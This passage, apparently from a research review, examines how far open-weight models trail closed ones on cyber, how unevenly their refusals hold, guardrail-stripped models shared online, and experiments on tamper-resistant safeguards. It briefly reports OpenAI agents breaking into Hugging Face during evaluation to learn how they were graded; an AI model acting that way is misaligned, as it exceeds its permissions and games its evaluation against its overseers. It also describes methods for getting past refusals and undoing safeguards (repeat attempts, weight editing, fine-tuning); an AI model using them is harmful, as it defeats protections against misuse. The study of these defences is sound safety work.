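AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models. On 70 short tasks that tested particular skills, the model performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

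Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, while CAISI puts it four months behind. Each organisation combines a different set of tests, and the AISI results show that the gap can vary by three months between short and long tasks.

On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The result is therefore evidence about small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered.

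AISI sees the gap as time to prepare, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The figures cover only cyberattacks, and AISI warns against applying them to other capabilities. An open model that is four months behind in writing exploits might be much further behind in biology, or hardly behind at all.

### Uneven protection at release

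Laboratory studies of guardrail removal usually start with requests that the original model refuses, which tend to be openly harmful. This makes a model's protection look more uniform than it is. CAISI tested the unmodified GLM-5.2 in several ways and found that its refusals depended heavily on what the tester asked and how.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 cyberattack requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI then gave it from ExploitBench, which it could work on for up to 300 turns. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 28%, but other testers had similar results. AISI found recent open models "largely unimpeded by safeguards" in its cyber tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task,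 but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

CAISI tested models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models but many more than US models, and its answers contained more relevant detail than the US models' answers. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

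The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a starker result for the same model, GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Z.ai co-wrote Tse and colleagues' general risk framework but published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

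| Subject | Tester | What GLM-5.2 was asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CAISI | 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most |
| Cyber | CAISI | 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused none |
| Cyber | SaferAI, in The Next Web | Offensive cyber tasks | Refused none |
| Biology | CAISI | Sensitive questions | Answered more than US models, fewer than other Chinese models |
| Biology | SaferAI, in The Next Web | Dual-use tasks | Refused none |

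SaferAI and CAISI seem to disagree about whether GLM-5.2 refuses cyber requests, but CAISI's own two results differ just as much. The most likely explanation is that the model refuses requests that state a criminal purpose but not technical tasks that a security professional might also set. CAISI draws the same conclusion from its cyber results. The choice of questions may also explain the difference in biology results, since dual-use tasks could sound more innocent than CAISI's sensitive questions, though neither tester has published the questions side by side.

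This pattern may be partly deliberate. Defenders also need to write exploits to show that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair works, so a model that refused all such tasks would be less useful to them. The developer of a closed model can allow this work only for trusted customers, but the developer of an open-weight model has to choose one set of refusals for everyone.

CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards on, including filters for particular subjects where the developer had them. It tested GLM-5.2 without any, because someone who downloads the model gets none. This is a fair comparison of what users encounter, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2's refusal training is worse, since filters may have blocked some of the biology questions that the US models would otherwise have answered.

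CAISI's biology test is also limited because it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. We therefore know that the published model answers many sensitive biology questions, but not how much useful help it could give an attacker who had removed the rest of its refusals.

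### What uneven protection does to the measurements

Uneven protection makes the safety gap harder to interpret, because a small gap can mean either that a model lacks the knowledge to be dangerous or that its safeguards never applied to the dangerous task. The unmodified GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its safety gap on those tasks is therefore zero, although it is one of the most capable models of its kind.

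The choice of test prompts also affects the results of experiments on selective removal. Suppose someone edits a model like GLM-5.2 to suppress refusals about cyberattacks. A tester who uses openly malicious requests would see a large fall in refusals, while one who uses exploit-development tasks would see none, even though both are testing the same edit in the same category.

Claims that biological weapons refusals stayed intact are less reassuring if the model often failed to refuse before the edit. If a model refuses 40% of sensitive biology questions both before and after an edit, the edit has done no damage, but the model still answers most of the questions.

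An attacker who wants an exploit may not need to remove any guardrails. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both helped with exploit development as released, so a user could get that help without affecting the models' refusals about biology. In such cases, the biology refusals survive because nobody had a reason to change the weights, which isn't evidence that the model handles the two subjects separately. The Cracken researchers separated the two subjects most clearly in Kimi K2, Kimi K3's predecessor. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyberattacks, so it doesn't show whether the newer model refuses requests about biological weapons, either as released or after its weights are edited.

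## What is observed in circulation and use

People openly share models that have been modified in this way. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hosting platform carried more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed, and that many were still there in November. There is much less evidence about who uses these models and what harm they have done.

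### What the count measures

The figure of 6,500 depends on labels that uploaders choose. It misses modified models without such a label and includes labeled models in which the guardrail removal failed. It may also count the same modification several times, because people often upload one model in several compressed sizes. A label such as "uncensored" doesn't show what people want the model for, since some use it to write violent or sexual fiction. The figure also doesn't measure how many people use these models, and a few popular ones could account for most of the downloads.

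Some uploaders advertise their models for attacking computer systems, but this may describe the intended customers better than it describes the edit. The little evidence available suggests that the uploaders removed refusals broadly, not only those about cyberattacks. One uploader claims that an edited GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is in line with Anthropic's results for its own edit of the same model. If a fifth of the uploader's test requests concerned biological weapons, the model could refuse at most 37.5% of those, even if all its refusals were in that category. The modified versions of Kimi K2 that the Cracken researchers found in circulation had also lost most of their refusals in every category.

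### The dispute over Hugging Face's policy

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that anyone designed it for those purposes, so the policy doesn't clearly cover most of the 6,500 models.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader kept another edited GLM-5.3 on the platform, under a name that didn't mention attacks, and required users to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models stayed up even though their descriptions mentioned attacks. The creators of one said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a victim types). Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had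 removed one model and not the others.

If a rule depends on a model's advertised purpose, an uploader can comply by rewriting the description without changing the weights. A rule based on what a model will do would be harder to evade, but it could ban models that nobody has modified. The published GLM-5.2, for instance, refused none of the exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that offering the stripped model to everyone is a different matter. People who download an edited GLM-5.3 don't need the money or skill to edit it, but they still need expensive hardware to run such a large model. Free downloads therefore help casual users more when the model is small.

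### The demand for models that don't refuse

The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the developer also claims most of the demand comes from legitimate research. This claim is hard to check because people don't have to explain why they download a model, and the developer has an obvious interest in it being true.

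But some of the demand is legitimate. Woodward is concerned about mass distribution, but he accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. The Cracken researchers also wanted their edited models for authorised work.

The best-known example of this need comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company confirmed that an AI agent had broken into its systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*). When Hugging Face investigated, US models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's code and ask how it works, and a criminal hoping to reuse the code might send much the same request. A hosted model's safeguards can't easily distinguish the two requests unless the provider has already verified the customer.

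The episode is good evidence that defenders need at least one capable model that will do security work. It is weaker evidence that they need models with their safeguards removed, because GLM-5.2 as published already helps with many technical security tasks. It gives no reason to remove refusals about biological weapons, which were irrelevant to the investigation.

Arditi, whose work underlies abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He reportedly wants researchers to study how to customise a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle course between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. Selective removal is one attempt at this. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't justify the risks.

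### Evidence of criminal use

Criminals also want models that don't refuse. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground marketplaces that sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. Some of these products may be open-weight models with edited weights, and others closed models with a prompt that gets around the refusals. In an earlier forecast of threats up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it almost certain that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models.

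Misuse of closed models is better documented. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises Anthropic's findings on 832 accounts, of which 67.3% had used AI to write malware and 6.5% had used it to help move through networks they had already broken into. These users did not need an open-weight model. However, Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. The available records therefore overstate closed models' share of misuse by an unknown amount.

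The most direct official evidence about open models is the NCSC's blog post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security teams built these frameworks to test their own defences. Compared with human attackers, the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

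The NCSC attributes the low cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers sell access to hosted models, which can be open or closed, and the agency doesn't estimate how many attacks used each kind. It also doesn't say that attackers had modified the open models. They may not have needed to, since the published version of Kimi K3 attempted exploits and simulated attacks.

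One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it. But a framework can run with different models, so knowing that an attack used Artex doesn't show which model was involved or whether someone had removed its refusals.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, to find out how they were being graded. This is the one prominent break-in where the models are known, and it did not involve a modified open-weight model.

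### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in October 2026 that fears about open-weight models and cyberattacks were exaggerated. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, many people described it as a new kind of weapon that could cause mass disruption in the wrong hands. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the first open model to reach Mythos Preview's level. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. In his view, there would have been clearly more incidents, but existing trends would have sped up rather than risk suddenly jumping.

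He also said that people who warned that open models would cripple computer infrastructure had made a testable prediction, and that he expected it to fail.

Lambert returned to the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". He largely stands by it but admits to being nervous, and notes that he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word, because he expects companies to go through an expensive and difficult change in how they maintain software. He gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

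One explanation for why capable models haven't caused more damage is that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to put the page online and get the right people to visit it. Defenders can use AI too, and Lambert leans towards seeing open models as a source of balance between attack and defence.

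Others share parts of this view. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cites experts who believe that established security practices and policy choices can largely control the risks. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, accuses influential commentators of combining different kinds of report, such as attacks on companies and discoveries of software flaws, into a more frightening story. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, to find the October flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The discovery is evidence that AI can find serious flaws, but not that criminals are doing so with open models.

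### What each side should expect to see

Joshua Saxe, who was the technical lead for AI security at Meta, considers the open model GLM-5.2 a more urgent problem than Mythos (*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). His concerns include attackers who secretly find and exploit unknown flaws, and fine-tuned open models that run long scams with little human supervision. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he discusses how states could train open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons, although he also thinks that AI has favoured defenders so far. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from a June warning by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that its members no longer believe anyone can keep such capabilities from malicious users.

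Both sides expect attacks to increase, so an increase alone can't settle the dispute. They disagree more about the kind of attack and how well existing defences work.

| Evidence | If open models cause a sudden jump in risk | If they accelerate existing attacks | Reported by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | Steep rise | Clear rise | Marked rise since September |
| Weaknesses exploited | Many newly discovered ones | Mostly known ones, exploited faster | None new in the attacks the NCSC described |
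| Established defences | Often fail | Stop most attacks | Would have prevented nearly all of what the NCSC saw |
| Damage | Widespread failure of public services | Costly but contained incidents | Downtime, footholds in networks, a breach at the European Commission |

So far the evidence fits Lambert's account better. The NCSC says that the tools the AI agents use give a typical attacker no new capability. But its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable. The current attacks are easy to detect, though the agency warns this may change if future frameworks put more emphasis on stealth.

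The evidence is also early. Lambert was writing about two months after the release of GLM-5.3, and victims can take months to notice an intrusion. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC described a marked rise in attacks, though on familiar weaknesses. People at a conference that Mowshowitz describes expected the internet to become severely hostile between April and October 2027 (6 to 12 months from October 2026), so it is too early to check their forecast.

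### The problem of attribution

A victim usually sees network traffic and malicious code, which don't reliably show which model produced them. If the attacker used a closed model, the company hosting it may have records of the conversation. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machine, investigators may have to seize the machine or find records the attacker left behind. They would then need to compare the weights with the published version to learn whether anyone had modified them. They would also need to check whether the published model would have refused, because if it would have complied, removing the guardrails made no difference.

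Lambert can't treat the lack of identified cases as proof that modified models are harmless. Attacks rose after the release of GLM-5.3, but his critics can't attribute the rise to modified models on timing alone, because new frameworks and resold access to closed models could have produced the same rise.

A simple calculation shows how much can stay hidden. Suppose modified models contribute to an average of n incidents a year, and investigators publicly trace a fraction d of them to such a model. If the incidents are independent, the chance of a year with no identified case is

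e^(−nd).

If there were 1,000 cyberattacks a year (an invented figure) and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being traced, there would be a 37% chance of identifying none that year. If better attribution raised the chance of tracing each attack to 1 in 100, the chance of identifying none would fall below 0.01%, and a year without identified cases would be strong evidence that there were far fewer than 1,000 attacks.

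### Why biology is different

There is no public record of a biological attack involving a modified model, but this is weak evidence of safety. If modified models led to one such attack every ten years on average, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in a given year, even if investigators identified every case. A single attack could still be severe enough to make that rate unacceptable.

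Cyberattacks are common and easy to repeat, and many failed attempts leave traces on the target's systems. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and may give up without anyone noticing. The authorities may also keep a foiled plot secret. A lack of known incidents could mean that models give little useful help, that few people want to use them this way, that attempts fail at a later stage, or that attempts are under way undetected. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

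The visible market for modified models does not measure the biological risk either. Stokel-Walker looked for models that could be used in cyberattacks, so his examples concern hacking. But if broad removal of guardrails is as common as the available figures suggest, many people who download a model for security work get one that also no longer refuses requests about pathogens.

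## Experiments on safeguards built to survive modification

People who remove a model's guardrails usually remove them in every category. A developer who wants protection against biological weapons to last must therefore make refusals harder to remove, or ensure that an attacker gains little by removing them. Researchers have tried both, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has held up better than reinforcing its refusals, but the best evidence comes from small models and concerns factual knowledge of biology.

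### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training takes no account of what happens when somebody later fine-tunes the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the later attack part of the training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material, as an attacker would, and measures how well the copy now handles that material. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will do worse, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times. In simplified form, it minimises

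λ₁ × danger(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × damage(θ),

where θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The first term measures the dangerous ability of the attacked copy. The second measures how far the original model's ordinary behaviour has drifted, and the two λs set the balance between them.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers defined "danger". When they rewarded large errors in the attacked copy, the model learned to produce them only in the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty in the copy's predictions blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

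Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used TAR to suppress knowledge. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing would score 25%. They then attacked the model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

| Subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, average after attack | Best other method, average after attack | General knowledge, before → after TAR |
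|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

An attacker needs only one attack to work, and these averages could look strong even if one did. In biology, the attacks recovered on average 17% of what TAR had suppressed. That could mean that every attack recovered a little, or that about four of the 26 recovered everything and the rest failed. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks, including some that train only a small add-on to the weights, did much better than others.

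TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the model with ordinary refusal training gave harmful answers to 72.5% of requests on average, compared with 63.9% for the model with TAR. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Small changes to the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the published attacks on TAR and on an earlier defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model protected this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

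The original RepNoise test always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the training speeds, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. They also ran three of the original attacks on TAR's biology safeguard five times each. The best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to the original model's score. An attacker can easily repeat a run and keep the best result, so the best of five is a fairer test than a single attempt.

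TAR's protection also depended on the attacker's software and training schedule. In the attacks that failed, the first few training steps had gone badly wrong and damaged the model. Attacks that avoided this instability worked reliably. Much of the knowledge came back even when the researchers trained the model on harmless text, which suggests that TAR had hidden it rather than erased it.

The format of the questions also affected the scores. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions as a chat and read its full replies. TAR's developers then released a second version that did not have this weakness, but it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Compared with the original model, its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics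 and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming.

The biology safeguard also weakened refusals on other subjects. On one broad test of harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers 22% of the time, the first TAR version 58% and the second 32%. The damage resembles the spillover from removing guardrails, but it came from an attempt to add one. Qi and colleagues suspect that the new training partly undid the model's original refusal training.

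Tamirisa and colleagues first said that TAR could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the latest version of their paper, from February 2025, says "hundreds". Casper and colleagues similarly report that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed for tamper-resistant training is several hundred steps, usually with large losses in general knowledge and fluency. TamperBench tested five hardened versions of a Llama model and found an effective attack on every one.

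### Abliteration-Resistant Tuning

TAR and most defences like it are designed to withstand fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether they also withstand weight editing, which needs no training. Their main test covered TAR and SEAM, a defence that arranges the weights so that changes making the model better at harmful tasks tend to make it worse at everything else.

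On three sets of harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time before the edit and 73% to 96% of the time afterwards. This is expected, because SEAM takes effect only when someone trains the model, and the edit involves no training. TAR did better, giving harmful answers 26% of the time after the edit on one set of requests. But the model with TAR scored only 47% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68% for the original model, so it may have given fewer harmful answers partly because it was less able to answer questions of any kind.

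These figures favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. An attacker limited to ten variants, chosen using separate test requests, still achieved about 85% of the full effect on average. The paper also reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test of TAR, so its exact scores for that defence are uncertain.

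Kuo and colleagues developed Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART) to resist such edits, applying TAR's general idea to weight editing. At each training step, ART finds the edit that makes the model most likely to give harmful answers. It then works out how the edited model's weights would need to change to make those answers less likely, and applies that change to the original weights. It also trains the original model to keep refusing. Over many steps, this should produce a model that remains hard to use for harm even after someone edits out its refusal direction.

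The next table shows how often the Llama model gave harmful answers after each kind of attack, in a separate experiment that tested more defences.

| Added safeguard | After fine-tuning | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 74% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

ART made weight editing less effective but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both, but an attacker who chose the more effective attack would still get harmful answers two thirds of the time. On a much smaller Gemma model, ART reduced the rate of harmful answers after weight editing from 93% to 49%. The Gemma model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

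Models protected with TAR gave harmful answers to 26% of requests after weight editing in the first experiment and 83% in the second, although both experiments used the same type of Llama model and the same benchmark. This difference supports Qi and colleagues' warning that durability results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

Proud and Fram got a similar result with a defence that creates decoys to mislead anyone looking for the refusal direction. Of the 12 models they trained this way, five passed their initial checks. An edit tailored to the defence then reduced the refusal rate of all five from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%.

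None of these studies reports whether hardened refusals about biological weapons last longer than those about cyberattacks. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a lasting defence would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models differed mainly in whether their training text included material related to biological threats.

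The researchers filtered the text in two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Roughly 91% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model, trained on examples that included some labelled by experts, then scored the rest to separate threat-related documents from ordinary biology. The program discarded any document that scored above a set threshold. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

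A keyword search takes little compute but can't distinguish a paper on making a pathogen more transmissible from a school lesson that mentions pathogens. The second stage lets the developer keep more harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The stronger one skipped the second stage and discarded every document the blocklist had caught, which was 8.4% of the text in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker one used the second stage only in the final phase, where it discarded 5% of the text. All the models trained on the same total amount, about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

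It was hard to test whether the filtered models lacked biology knowledge, because a model could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions just by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers removed questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

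O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models still showed little of that knowledge, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added to finished models. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

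The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour. It used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text originally used to train the model. A determined attacker could afford much more computing, though finding enough good text might be harder. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether obtaining the data is a real obstacle. They are not independent judges of *Deep Ignorance*, because Casper and O'Brien led both papers.

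### When the prompt supplies the information

Data filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of biology papers and had an AI model write a question about each one that a non-expert could answer only by reading the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary.

Circuit breaking made both filtered and unfiltered models much worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defences survived when the researchers first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary, both of which an attacker with the weights can do.

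This matters less if a search engine can find the dangerous passage, because the user could then have read it without an AI model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. A model adds more if it can find scattered passages, recognise which ones are reliable and combine them into a plan. Human experts search their own fields better than beginners do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field might also search it badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

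O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping it would compete with the truth during a later attack. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. Perhaps even false documents that sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

### Why filtering doesn't always work

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company reduced the biology text in the model's pre-training and expected it to do worse on biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology text was not reduced. But gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. OpenAI concluded that filtering had not led to "easy wins", but added that attackers might not gain much by putting the biology text back.

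The two results may be compatible. OpenAI reduced the biology text, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything on a particular subject, preferring to discard too much rather than too little. Gpt-oss is also far more capable than their models and might work out more from what remained. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail about its filter to tell which difference matters.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data. After safety training, some of their models resisted certain prompt-based attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can leave out, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request needs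 no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning about pathogens but can't make it reliably refuse to discuss them.

### Biological models that recover filtered abilities

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this worked in the 7-billion-parameter version, using a set of tests called BioRiskEval.

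First, they fine-tuned the model on groups of related viruses but held back one species from each group. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the genetic sequence of the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. Closely related viruses resemble one another, so an attacker doesn't need data on the exact species.

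Recovery was much harder between more distantly related viruses. When the researchers held back a whole genus (a group of related species), 1,000 training steps reduced the model's prediction error by about 20% in one virus family, still short of the harmless baseline. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Filtering out a broad group therefore offers more protection than filtering out a few species, if the attacker also lacks data on the rest of that group.

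Second, the researchers tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect viruses. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.164, but Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without changing the weights, by fitting a simple formula to the model's internal activity. An unfiltered model of proteins did about equally well, so the filter seems to have suppressed Evo 2's direct predictions without removing the information they depend on.

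The recovered ability is weak, however. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how the mutations rank. The same technique gave a correlation of about 0.10 when applied to a Llama language model that was not trained on genetic sequences. Much of the apparent knowledge may therefore come from the fitted formula or from simple patterns in the sequences. Scale AI, which helped run the study, considers Evo 2's predictions too unreliable to weaponise easily today.

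Another difference is that O'Brien and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*) asked a language model for facts, while Wei and colleagues (BioRiskEval) measured how well a model recognised patterns that many organisms share. A developer can remove documents that state a fact from the training data, but a model may still learn a shared pattern from harmless examples. Casper and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the effects of filtering last longer when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a narrow topic.

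### Deleting a capability from a finished model

A developer may discover a dangerous capability only after training, when retraining from scratch would be very expensive. Proud and Fram looked for a method that would delete one such capability, withstand both fine-tuning and weight editing, and leave neighbouring skills intact. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities: facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to program in Perl. Testing whether a deletion lasts requires trying to restore what was deleted. With a real weapons capability, researchers would need to assemble dangerous training material and might produce a working method for recovering the capability. With Perl, they can run the test safely and publish the details. They can also measure Perl ability objectively by running the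 model's programs to see whether they work.

The disadvantage is that a stand-in may behave differently from the real thing. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and knowing who directed a film is much simpler than planning a laboratory procedure.

Models could often still access deleted facts when the question took another form. One type of edit disrupts a model's internal activity on the chosen subject at a single layer. At the latest of the three layers the researchers tried, it made models much worse at picking the right completion of a geography statement. When asked for a yes or no on each candidate answer, the same models still identified every correct one. All 24 versions of this edit also damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed.

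Models trained to refuse geography questions could likewise pick the right answer from most lists that contained it, which shows that they still recognised these easy facts. But an attacker would have learned little from them, because a much smaller model had written the lists, and its most frequent suggestion was right on 85% of all the questions, compared with 84% for the refusing model's choice.

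Programming skill was harder to remove cleanly. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model could solve fell slowly to 46%, then dropped to 11% within six training steps. A drop this sudden makes it hard to stop at the right moment. The researchers tried to do so in five new runs, but three of the runs damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, before removing enough Perl. In five more runs, they tried to protect Bash during training, but all five still damaged it before removing enough Perl.

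The broad edits did too much damage. Editing a single layer removed the target amount of Perl skill in all five attempts without exceeding the limits on damage, but fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost skill every time.

Proud and Fram also tried four ways of finding the weights or internal features responsible for a fact or concept. None clearly led to better results than editing without trying to find them.

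Researchers often train with precise numbers, but developers usually publish the weights in a rounded format that takes less space. Rounding can erase very small changes. In the gentlest attack on Perl, rounding erased 82% of the skill the attacker had apparently recovered, while stronger attacks lost almost nothing. Rounding can also erase a developer's gentle safety edits, so testers need to examine the exact file that the developer will release.

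### Do biology and cyber differ?

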